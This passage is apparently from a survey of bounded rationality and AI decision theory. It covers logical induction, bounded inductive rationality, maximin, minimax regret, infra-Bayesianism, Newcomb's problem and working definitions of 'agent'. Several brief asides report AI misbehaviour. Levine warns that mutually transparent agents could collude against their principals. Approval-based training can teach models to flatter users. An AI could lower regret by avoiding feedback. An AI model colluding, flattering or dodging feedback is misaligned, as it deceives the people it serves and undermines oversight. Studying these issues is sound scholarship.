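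The theory also gives an inductor no way to select which sentences should get more computation, even if an agent urgently needs a probability for one of them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes work on a different approach, which estimates a particular quantity from explicit but inconclusive arguments about it, whereas an inductor relies on methods that have done well so far.

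An agent also can't simply use an inductor's prices to calculate the expected utility of each option, because it would need to know what would happen if it took an option that it is already sure it won't take. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, assuming it is false leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows. An agent that can predict its own choice has the same problem with the options it will reject, and logical induction doesn't guarantee sensible answers about them.

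### Bounded inductive rationality

In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, an agent faces an endless series of choices. In round t it picks one of the available options, states an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't pick, so it avoids the question of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

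In each round, a hypothesis also specifies a recommended option and the numerical reward promised for choosing it. An agent is rational relative to a set of hypotheses if it meets two requirements.

The first is no overestimation. The agent's average overestimate after T rounds is

(1/T) Σ (eₜ − rₜ),

and in the long run this must not stay above zero by any fixed amount.

The second is coverage. Whenever a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent counts as rejecting it. The agent may reject a hypothesis any finite number of times without a reason. To go on rejecting it forever, the agent must also keep testing it, which means choosing what it recommends in some set of rounds M. The hypothesis's record is

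Σ (rₜ − promiseₜ), over the rounds in M so far,

and this must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. For example, if a hypothesis always promises 0.9 and its tests earn 0.5 on average, its record is about −40 after 100 tests and keeps falling, so the agent may go on rejecting it. A hypothesis that promises 0.6 and always delivers 0.6 has a record of zero, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting it.

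The promises are meant to prevent unfair tests. Suppose the options are just amounts of reward, and the agent compares two rules by their average results. The first rule always takes the largest amount. The second takes the smallest amount above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the first rule only when the options are 0.1 and 0.4, and the second only when they are 0.6 and 0.9, the first earns 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse rule looks better. But the first rule can promise 0.9 when the options are 0.6 and 0.9. An agent that takes 0.6 in those rounds is rejecting that promise, even though any test of the rule there would yield 0.9.

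To show that such agents are possible, Oesterheld and colleagues have the hypotheses bid in an auction. Each bids the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent's overestimates small on average. But each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so even a discredited hypothesis can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

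This agent unavoidably needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. If it were as fast as they are, a hypothesis could compute what the agent was about to choose, recommend something else and predict a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever testing it.

### Betting on π, round after round

In the repeated version of the π bet, the agent chooses in each round t between a known amount xₜ and the value of the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. The positions grow so quickly that calculating the digits soon becomes impractical. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the agent can't predict these digits better than chance, though they knew of no proof of this. Suppose xₜ alternates between 0.6 and 0.2.

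| Policy | When the certain amount is 0.6 | When it is 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the certain amount | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Always bet on the digit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Take 0.6, but bet when the amount is 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The two requirements lead to the last policy in four steps.

1. No overestimation does very little by itself. An agent could always bet on the digit and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1. Its estimates would average 0.5, as would its rewards.
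2. Now add a hypothesis that recommends the certain amount and promises exactly xₜ. Its record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After some point the agent's estimate is therefore at least xₜ in every round. Since it can't overestimate in the long run, it must earn at least 0.40 on average. It could still do this by always taking the certain amount.
3. Add another hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than half, say 0.49. Its tests earn 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent must eventually stop rejecting this hypothesis too. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, which pushes the agent's estimate up to at least 0.5 in the long run.
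4. The estimate must now be at least the larger of xₜ and 0.5, which averages 0.55. The agent has to earn that much, and without predicting the digits it can do so only by following the last policy in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The agent only had to find out that a modest claim about the digits kept proving true, and it never needed a probability for any particular digit.

### The adversarial offer

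In another of their examples, the agent can take a certain reward of ½ or open a box. The box contains a reward of 1 if the agent's program, when run on this same problem, takes the ½, and nothing otherwise.

A logically omniscient agent knows what its own program will do. If it knows that it will take the ½, the box is worth 1, so it should open the box. If it knows that it will open the box, the box is worth nothing, so it should take the ½. Either way, the best option is the one it knows it won't take, so no agent can both be logically omniscient and always take the option it knows to be best.

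Oesterheld and colleagues' agent has no such difficulty when it faces the offer repeatedly. One hypothesis recommends the certain ½ and promises ½. Its record is always zero, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least ½, and the agent must earn that much on average. The box yields nothing whenever the agent opens it, so the agent has to take the ½ in nearly every round. Another hypothesis may recommend the box and promise 1. The agent has to keep testing this hypothesis, but each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 1, and the tests can be rare enough to barely reduce the agent's average reward.

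This agent has high regret, if regret is the gap between its reward and what the other option was worth. It gets ½ each time, while the rule that sets the value of the unopened box makes that box worth 1. An agent could avoid this sort of regret by tossing a coin that nobody else could predict. But Oesterheld and colleagues argue that avoiding regret is sometimes the wrong aim. Let p be the probability that an agent picks option A, and suppose A is worth ¼ + p/2, while option B is worth p/4 more than A. An agent that always picks A gets ¾ and has a regret of ¼, because B would have given it 1. An agent that always picks B has no regret, because A would have given it the same reward, but it gets only ¼, the smallest reward available.

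### Guaranteed payoffs, lotteries and games

Oesterheld and colleagues prove several general results for agents that cover every hypothesis computable within a given time limit. If such an agent can quickly identify an option with a guaranteed payoff in each round, its long-run average reward will be at least the average of those guarantees. So nobody can extract money from it indefinitely if it can always walk away.

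If one option in each round is a lottery whose average payoff the agent can quickly calculate, the agent will earn at least that average in the long run. The same is true if the payoffs depend on a sequence that isn't random but looks random to the agent, such as remote digits of π. Payoffs look random to the agent if no rule within its computing limits can pick out rounds in which they are better or worse than average.

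The result about games concerns two such agents that play each other repeatedly. Suppose each gets 0.75 if they both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and 0.25 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets nothing. Each agent can guarantee itself 0.25 by defecting, so it will earn at least that on average. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, some pair of rational agents will come as close to it as we like. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems.

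Cooperation is possible because of how the agents run their tests, even though each agent cares only about the current round and defecting always gives a higher reward in that round. Suppose each estimates a reward of 0.7, and a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises 1. In the proof, the agents coordinate so that whenever one tests this hypothesis, the other defects too. The test yields 0.25, the hypothesis's record falls by 0.75, and both agents can go back to cooperating. This shows that rational agents could cooperate, but not that they would, since the same theorem allows two agents to settle at an average of 0.3 each.

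Levine discusses agents that can read each other's code. One well-known design, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If it doesn't find a proof in time, it has no other basis for deciding, whereas a logical inductor could still assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation. Levine also warns that agents this transparent to one another could collude against the people they work for.

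### Where the standard is weak

The theory doesn't settle the problem it began with. An agent that faces the bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit only once can choose either option and still meet both requirements, because they constrain only its long-run behaviour. Nor can an evaluator who has watched an agent for a million rounds show that it violates the standard, since those rounds don't affect whether it meets the requirements in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this and say that no theory could supply the right odds for every individual mathematical bet. But to test a real system, an evaluator would need a version that sets deadlines for meeting the requirements.

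The standard is also myopic, because it judges each choice by the reward in that round. An agent can therefore refuse to give up a reward of 0.1 now for much better options later without being irrational by this standard. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a different kind of auction, in which hypotheses bid for combinations of rounds, might fix this.

An agent is rational only relative to the hypotheses it covers. If the only hypothesis in the π example recommends the certain amount, an agent that always takes that amount counts as rational, even though it averages 0.40 instead of 0.55. A larger set of hypotheses makes the standard harder to meet but also requires more computation. An evaluator should therefore fix the set before seeing how the agent behaves, as with the agent's other bounds.

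### Two answers to limited computation

Bounded optimality judges a designer's choice of program by whether it is the best one the machine can run, whereas bounded inductive rationality judges how an agent learns. In the single π bet, one short program takes the digit and another takes the 0.6, and any machine can run either. If the digit is 1, the first program earns more, so it is bounded-optimal, but the designer would have to calculate the digit to know this. Bounded optimality makes no allowance for the designer's ignorance of mathematics. This is less of a problem if the program will face many bets on digits at unpredictable positions. It can't store all the answers, so if there is no fast way to predict the digits, the best program will take the certain amount whenever that amount is above ½.

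Under bounded optimality, a program that takes the certain amount in the adversarial offer is better than one that opens the box, because it gets ½ and the other gets nothing. The contradiction disappears because the designer compares whole programs, but Oesterheld and colleagues warn that it could return if someone were predicting the designer.

The two standards have complementary strengths. Bounded optimality applies from the first decision and can take later consequences into account, but the designer needs to know how likely each environment is, and finding the best program is usually very hard. Oesterheld and colleagues give a general method that works for any series of choices, but it guarantees good results only eventually. They leave open whether a stronger version could also make an agent's beliefs consistent, as logical induction does, and whether their theory could help people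 build better systems.

A related question is how to compare systems that use different amounts of computation. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) defines a system's grasp as the performance it can reach at each level of computational work, with a fixed limit on the information it receives about the task. One system has a better grasp than another if it can perform at least as well as the other at every level of work. Two chess programs can't be ranked this way if one plays better when both run for a second and the other plays better when both run for an hour.

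The limit on information matters because a hint can replace a lot of work. An agent with a table of the right digits of π can look up the answer to even the hardest bet. Sunehag treats making such a table as a separate task, whose value depends on how much work the table saves later. A myopic agent would have no reason to make one if doing so reduced its reward in the current round.

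## Decision rules that reject or reinterpret expected utility

An agent that could work out everything its beliefs imply would still need a rule for choosing when it didn't know what would happen. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility, but decision theorists have proposed others that can lead to different choices even when the options, information and utilities are the same. Satisficing also departs from maximising, but mainly to save search effort, whereas the rules compared here would differ even if thinking took no effort.

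Suppose an AI agent must move a company's database to a new server, over a network that is stable (S1) with probability 0.6 and unstable (S2) with probability 0.4. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state.

| Option | Payoff in S1 | Payoff in S2 | Expected utility | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copy everything at once | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
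| B: copy slowly and check each file | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| C: copy in batches | 8 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The best possible payoff is 10 in S1 and 4 in S2, so C has regrets of 2 and 2.5. An agent that maximises expected utility picks A, one that maximises its worst-case payoff picks B, and one that minimises its maximum regret picks C.

### The best worst case

Decision theorists call the rule that picks B maximin. It needs no probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody knows them, and it guarantees the agent at least 4. According to Puppe and Schlag (2006), a central objection is that the rule focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. Even if A's payoff in S1 were a million, maximin would still pick B.

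Maximin can also lead an agent to ignore useful information. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, considers a choice between a certain loss of 1 point and an option that loses 10 points in one state but gains 1 in the other. Suppose a free test identifies the state correctly 99% of the time. In the bad state, an agent that followed the test would average 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10) = −1.09. This is slightly worse than −1, so maximin favours ignoring the test and taking the certain loss. Savage calls this form of the rule "utterly untenable for statistics".

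The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler developed a less extreme version in the 1980s. Their agent has a set of probability distributions, or priors, instead of just one. It values an option f at

min over p in C of E_p[u(f)],

where C is the set of priors, u is a utility function and E_p is the average according to prior p. The agent picks the option with the highest value. If C contains one prior, this is ordinary expected utility. If C contains every prior, it is maximin. In the database example, the choice changes as the set grows:

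| Probability of S1 | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 5.4 | A |
| Between 0.4 and 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 4.1 | C |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | B |

One argument for using a set of priors comes from Daniel Ellsberg's example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single prior explains both preferences, because the first implies that the probability of black is below 1/3 and the second implies that it is above 1/3. An agent that allows for every possible proportion and compares bets by their worst-case chance of winning would have both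 preferences. That chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow".

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent's preferences fit their formula if and only if they satisfy a set of axioms that includes a weakened form of independence. Mixing each of two options with the same third option is required to preserve which is better only when the third option has a certain payoff. Another axiom, uncertainty aversion, says that if an agent is indifferent between two options, tossing a coin to choose between them must be at least as good as either. Someone might accept this in the urn example because a bet on either black or yellow could have no chance of winning, but letting a fair coin choose between the two bets gives a 1/3 chance whatever the proportions of black and yellow.

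Critics usually object that the formula is still too pessimistic. Leonid Hurwicz proposed averaging the worst and best cases, weighted by the agent's optimism. The philosopher Isaac Levi would permit any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one prior in the set. When the priors in the set assign S1 probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8, his rule permits A and C but not B.

The agent's choice can also depend on the exact boundaries of the set. If the lowest probability of S1 were 0.43 instead of 0.40, the agent would choose A instead of C. An agent that can't justify a precise probability may find it just as hard to justify a precise boundary for the set.

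### Minimax regret

Savage's alternative was to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In symbols, if I(f; i) is the payoff of option f in state i, the regret is

L(f; i) = max over g of I(g; i) − I(f; i),

where g ranges over all the available options. Savage called this quantity "loss" because "regret" seemed too emotional and suggested that the chooser would always find out about the error.

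This rule makes good use of the free test. Following the test has a regret of at most 0.09, while taking the certain loss has a regret of 2 if the state is the good one. Savage thought the rule was most attractive when cheap observations could make the largest regret small. Someone who follows it can then tell a critic with different opinions that the most they can lose is small, and the critic often can't say the same of the alternative. But *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) shows that, for any table with at least three states, there is some experiment for which the rule is still too pessimistic in Savage's sense.

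Herman Chernoff raised a different objection, that adding an option can change the choice between the original ones. Suppose the agent can also postpone moving the database, which pays 0 in S1 and 8 in S2. The best payoff in S2 is now 8, so the largest regrets become 8 for A, 6 for B, 6.5 for C and 10 for postponing. The agent switches from C to B, although it doesn't choose to postpone and nothing about B or C has changed. Savage compares this to a customer who chooses duck over chicken on hearing that the butcher also has geese. He replies that the rule is only a rule of thumb and wasn't meant to identify the best option. Such a switch may also be reasonable for a committee whose members disagree, since a new option can change which compromise they will accept.

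The rule can give odd advice when one state is very unlikely. Savage imagines an even-money bet in the 1950s that internal combustion engines would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Accepting and refusing have the same largest regret, so under the rule an agent that can randomise should toss a coin. An agent that maximises expected utility never has a reason to do this, because the coin toss's expected utility is the average of the two options' expected utilities and so can't be higher than both.

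If regret is something the agent feels, it also depends on what the agent finds out afterwards. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, counts regret only when the agent knows that another option would have been better. If our agent sees only its own payoff, choosing B never reveals whether the network was stable. Neither A nor C is better than B in both states, so B has no regret in this sense, and the agent should choose it instead of C. This could be a sensible model of a person who wants to avoid disappointment, but it seems a poor standard for an AI system, which could lower its regret by avoiding feedback.

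### Regret over time

Researchers in online learning, where a program makes a series of decisions and learns as it goes, compare its total reward with that of the best single option. If rₜ(a) is the reward for option a in round t, and aₜ is the option the program chose, its regret after T rounds is

R_T = max over a of Σ rₜ(a) − Σ rₜ(aₜ).

A program meets the no-regret standard if its average regret, R_T/T, falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the sequence of rewards. Such a program eventually does about as well per round as the best fixed option, though it can still make mistakes.

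One standard method chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(η × its total reward so far), where η controls how quickly the program shifts towards options that have done well. If there are N options, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the program observes what every option would have earned, then with a suitable η its expected regret after T rounds is at most √(T ln N / 2). For two options, this bound is about 6 after 100 rounds and 59 after 10,000, so the bound on average regret per round falls from about 0.06 to 0.006.

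The guarantee doesn't require a true prior because it holds for every sequence of rewards, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the method but can't predict the program's random choices. Without the randomness, the opponent could predict each choice and set that option's reward to 0 and the other's to 1. The program would earn nothing, while always choosing the better of the two options would have earned at least half the total reward available.

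The best fixed option can be a low standard. If two options take turns yielding 1 point while the other yields 0, each averages half a point per round, so a program that averages half a point has no regret even if it never detects the pattern.

A more serious problem arises when actions affect later rewards. Suppose a program plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who cooperates first and then copies the program's last move. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example: 0.75 each if both cooperate, 0.25 each if both defect, and 1 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. If the program always defects, it earns 25.75 points in 100 rounds. Its regret is zero, because always cooperating against the moves the opponent actually made would have earned a total of only 0.75. But if the program had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the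 program would have earned 75.

Researchers in reinforcement learning therefore usually compare the agent with the best policy, including that policy's effects on later situations. Over K attempts at a task, the regret adds up the gap that Foster's regret bound limits:

Σ (V* − V^πₖ), over attempts k = 1 to K,

where V* is again the value of the best policy and πₖ is the policy the agent used in attempt k. If each attempt starts afresh, an agent can learn from early mistakes, and they become a smaller and smaller share of the total.

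An agent may be unable to meet the no-regret standard if a mistake is permanent. Suppose it must go through one of two doors and can't come back. One leads to a reward of 1 every day and the other to nothing, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. However it chooses, its expected regret is at least 0.5 per day in one of the two possible worlds. Later learning can't reduce this regret, so we can't fairly call the agent irrational for failing to meet the standard.

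### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism combines worst-case choice over sets with learning. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Kosoy and Appel, 2020) starts from the problem that a real environment is too complicated for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe perfectly, partly because the environment contains the agent. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only one property of the environment, such as "every other bit is 0", and leave the rest open, so it corresponds to a set of possible environments. The agent can give ordinary probabilities to different hypotheses, but within each hypothesis it plans for the worst environment in the set.

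*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* points out that when an agent learns using a set of probabilities, the best plan before an observation can differ from the best action after it. This difficulty doesn't arise with a single prior. Kosoy and Appel give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the matching world, it gets 1 for naming the side correctly and 0 otherwise. In the reversed world, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

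The agent should say "tails" when the coin lands tails, because this helps in the matching world and makes no difference in the other. Before the toss, its plans for heads compare as follows:

| What it plans to say on heads | Average in the matching world | Average in the reversed world | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

It should therefore plan to say "tails". But once the coin has landed heads, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so the worst cases are equal and the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. Kosoy and Appel solve this by having the agent remember what it would have earned, on average, from the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in the matching world and 0.25 in the reversed one. Adding these amounts reproduces the table, and the agent still says "tails". Its choices are now consistent over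 time, but they depend on rewards it can no longer receive, and someone who cares only about the future could reasonably object to that.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) applies this approach to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown rewards. The paper gives each arm a set of possible distributions and defines regret as the gap between the agent's reward and the most it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets. In some cases regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret per round falls towards zero. The paper leaves the extension to reinforcement learning open.

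*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple infra-Bayesian agent on a two-armed bandit. One arm gave 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the arm that rewarded more often also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worst about whether the world was risky, while the Bayesian agents had a prior over whether it was. The table shows results for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

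| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. Even a roughly right prior might have been enough to match it. Judging by the reported regrets, an agent lost about 9.6 points on average each time it pulled the trapped arm, and 0.4 when it avoided the higher-reward arm in a safe world. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was which would therefore avoid the higher-reward arm if it assigned a risky world a probability above 4%.

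The infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret in mostly safe worlds. Its median regret was 39.6, equal to the regret from pulling the worse arm 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and also that their limits on regret still grow in proportion to time, so those limits don't meet the no-regret standard. Assuming the worst also doesn't help with the two doors, because both have the same worst case.

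### When the environment predicts the agent

Even people who agree to maximise expected utility can disagree about how to define it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise it left the box empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and the agent's utility is the amount of money it gets.

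Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the state of the world. It weights each state s by its probability given the action a:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a)u(a, s).

Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the values are

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it can bring about. The contents of the box are already fixed, so their probabilities are the same for both actions. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever q is.

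The main argument for evidential theory is that people who take one box usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. A defender of causal theory can reply that the predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, and that anyone who could see inside the opaque box would advise the agent to take both. Evidential theory also seems to give bad advice in other cases. Suppose a gene causes both a liking for chewing gum and a disease, and gum itself is harmless. If chewing gum is evidence of having the gene, evidential theory seems to recommend giving up gum, although this wouldn't prevent the disease. Some defenders of evidential theory answer that an agent who has already noticed its liking for gum learns nothing more about whether it has the gene by chewing it.

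A policy-based theory evaluates the agent's rule for choosing, including the effects of others predicting that rule. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends a policy of taking only one box, because a reliable predictor will usually have put the million in that box for an agent with that policy. The objection is that if both boxes were transparent, the theory could require an agent to leave behind $1,000 it could see and was free to take.

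Such cases can arise without a mysterious predictor. Aryal and colleagues give the example of human drivers who anticipate how a self-driving car will behave. They also tested their agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $10 and $1. It took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the point at which doing so has the higher average payoff. They had told the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how its predictions depended on the agent's policy, so the agent had nothing to learn. Its success seems to come from comparing policies rather than from assuming the worst.

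### What a verdict of "irrational" must name

Suppose an evaluator says the agent moving the database was irrational to choose C. To check this, we need to know the rule, the probabilities and the alternatives. If the rule is to maximise expected utility and the probability of S1 is 0.6, the evaluator is right, because A is worth 6 and C only 5.4. If the probability is 0.4, C is the best choice under the same rule, because it is worth 4.1 and A and B are each worth 4. If the rule is minimax regret, C is the right choice among the original three options, but not if the agent could also have postponed the move. If someone may have predicted the agent's choice, the evaluator must also say whether the probabilities depend on the action, on the policy or on neither.

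We can sometimes judge a choice without knowing the exact probabilities. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set. If the probability of S1 is between 0.4 and 0.8, C always has a higher expected utility than B, so we can criticise an expected-utility maximiser for choosing B over C. We can't criticise it for choosing A over C, or C over A, until we know more about the network.

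## Why a working definition may serve better than a universal one

An evaluator who has to name a rule, a set of probabilities and a list of alternatives before calling a choice irrational may wish that one definition settled all of this in advance. Researchers have not agreed on such a definition of rationality, or of agency. The argument for giving up the search runs as follows:

1. Different disciplines use "agent" and "rational" for different jobs.
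2. Every formal standard of rationality suits some settings and fails in others.
3. A definition broad enough to cover every use may exclude nothing.
4. So a discussion that crosses disciplines should choose its definitions to suit its purpose.

A definition chosen in this way is a working definition. It serves one stated purpose and need not hold anywhere else.

### Do the disciplines need different definitions?

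Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compared what four disciplines mean by rationality:

| | AI | Economics | Philosophy | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes something rational | The best outcome | Maximising utility | Logical reasoning | Disputed |
| What bounds rationality | Limited computation or time | Finite recursion, as when a player thinks only a few steps ahead about other players' thinking | Human limits on computation, knowledge and attention | The same human limits |
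| What counts as irrational | Failing to maximise expected utility | The same, or having inconsistent preferences | Unjustified or inconsistent beliefs or actions | Human biases and shortcuts, though this is disputed |

Psychologists have argued over what counts as rational. Many people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which breaks the laws of probability. Some psychologists treat such results as evidence that people reason irrationally, while others reply that people reason well, given their limits. More experiments of this kind won't settle the disagreement, because both sides accept that people give these answers.

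Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi doubt that a unified definition would help. A general framework could give researchers common ground for comparing systems, but it "may be too general to prove useful". They expect that even a definition made only for machines would need subdividing.

Different uses don't rule out a shared definition, though. A cook, a doctor and an astronomer care about temperature for different reasons, yet one definition serves all three. The survey also found that AI researchers, economists and psychologists all expect a rational agent to have consistent preferences. The case against a shared definition depends on whether the different uses require people to classify the same system differently.

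A working definition of "agent" sometimes serves better than a universal one, because law and AI use the word differently. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) compares Russell and Norvig's rational agent with the agent of American law. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, with that person's consent and under their control, and who can change their legal position, for example by signing a contract. An estate agent who sells a house far too cheaply is still a legal agent but probably not a rational one, while a chess program may choose its moves very well without representing anyone. Since neither definition includes the other, a definition that required both would be little use to a lawyer or a programmer.

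Desai and Riedl keep the legal and computer-science meanings of "agent" separate. They use agency law as a list of harms, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and then look for ways to prevent them in software. They also found that computer scientists' theory of agents contains nothing like the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes, a gap that was easier to see because they kept the two meanings apart. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) draws a similar contrast between software engineers, who use "agentic" for systems that pursue goals with tools, and philosophers, who want to know whether a system's intentions cause its actions.

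### Does every formal standard fail somewhere?

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that no definition of rationality serves every purpose, because perfect rationality and bounded optimality are hard to achieve and satisficing can miss the best outcome. This is a weak reason, since a standard that no machine can meet may still be the right way to measure how far a machine falls short.

Games provide better support for the premise. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists often treat equilibrium play as the rational choice, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite work showing that it can earn less than other strategies against an irrational opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each move with probability one third, which breaks even on average against anyone. Playing paper wins every round against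 someone who always plays rock. Decision rules such as maximin and minimax regret can also disagree given the same facts.

A defender of a universal definition could argue, largely correctly, that most of these standards are versions of a single one, which is to choose the best available option given one's goal, information and resources. With unlimited computation this becomes perfect rationality, and for a particular machine it becomes bounded optimality. But evaluators can't apply this standard until someone specifies what "best" and "available" mean, and that is usually what they disagree about.

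### Trained for one goal, judged by another

Language models illustrate this disagreement. Developers first train a model to predict the next token of a text, but users judge its answers by whether they are true and well reasoned. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call this tension the GenAI (generative AI) Evaluation Paradox.

Suppose that 70% of the texts containing the words "lightning never strikes" continue with "the same place twice". A model that gives this continuation a probability of 0.7 is predicting perfectly. But its most likely answer is false, because lightning often strikes the same tall building repeatedly. Whether the model is rational therefore depends on whether its goal is to predict text or to state truths. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that we would probably call models boundedly rational if they output only the numbers they use to represent text, and that we apply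 a human standard because they output language.

Further training changes the goal again. Developers often reward a model for answers that people rate highly, which can teach it to flatter them.

The paradox explains some apparent irrationality without excusing it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi acknowledge that almost nobody uses a language model only to predict text. A company that sells one as a medical adviser can't defend a dangerous answer as a likely continuation of the question, because the relevant goal for that product is good advice.

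### Does a broad definition exclude anything?

According to *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), "anything that does anything is an agent" in the most basic sense of the word. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) looked for a more substantial common core in seven well-known definitions, and report that all seven involve autonomy, an ability to affect the environment, and goals. But for Russell and Norvig's 1995 definition, their only evidence of a goal is the phrase about acting on the environment through effectors, which doesn't mention one. Without goals, the definitions share little more than sensing and acting, which a thermostat also does.

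The seven definitions also conflict. A 1997 definition requires an agent to pursue "its own agenda", while one from 1999 requires it to meet its "design objectives". A program that repairs software because a user asked it to may satisfy only the 1999 definition. A 2024 definition covers only systems powered by language models, so it excludes AlphaGo.

A broad definition can still rule things out, as "living thing" covers bacteria and whales but excludes rocks. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) proposes three minimum requirements for any AI agent. It must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and track the state of its environment across interactions. These requirements exclude thermostats and simple chatbots. But Bent also wants an agent's goals to adapt to the environment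 rather than stay fixed. That seems to exclude AlphaGo, whose only goal is to win, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count it as an agent.

A universal definition can exclude things, but only by overruling someone's use of the word "agent". This is a problem when people have a reason to study the excluded systems as agents, as researchers who train programs to play games clearly do.

Foster avoids the problem by giving a reason for excluding some systems. Foster defines an agent as a system with a goal, a memory, an interface with its environment, and a component that works out courses of action as it runs. This "deliberately restrictive" definition excludes a language model with no memory, a robot that follows a preset path, and a program that uses fixed rules to keep a group of servers in a preset state. Foster wants to identify systems whose behaviour programmers can't inspect in advance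 because it doesn't exist yet. The server program may be highly autonomous, but it doesn't raise that difficulty because its programmers wrote its rules before it ran.

### An index, a profile and a failure rate

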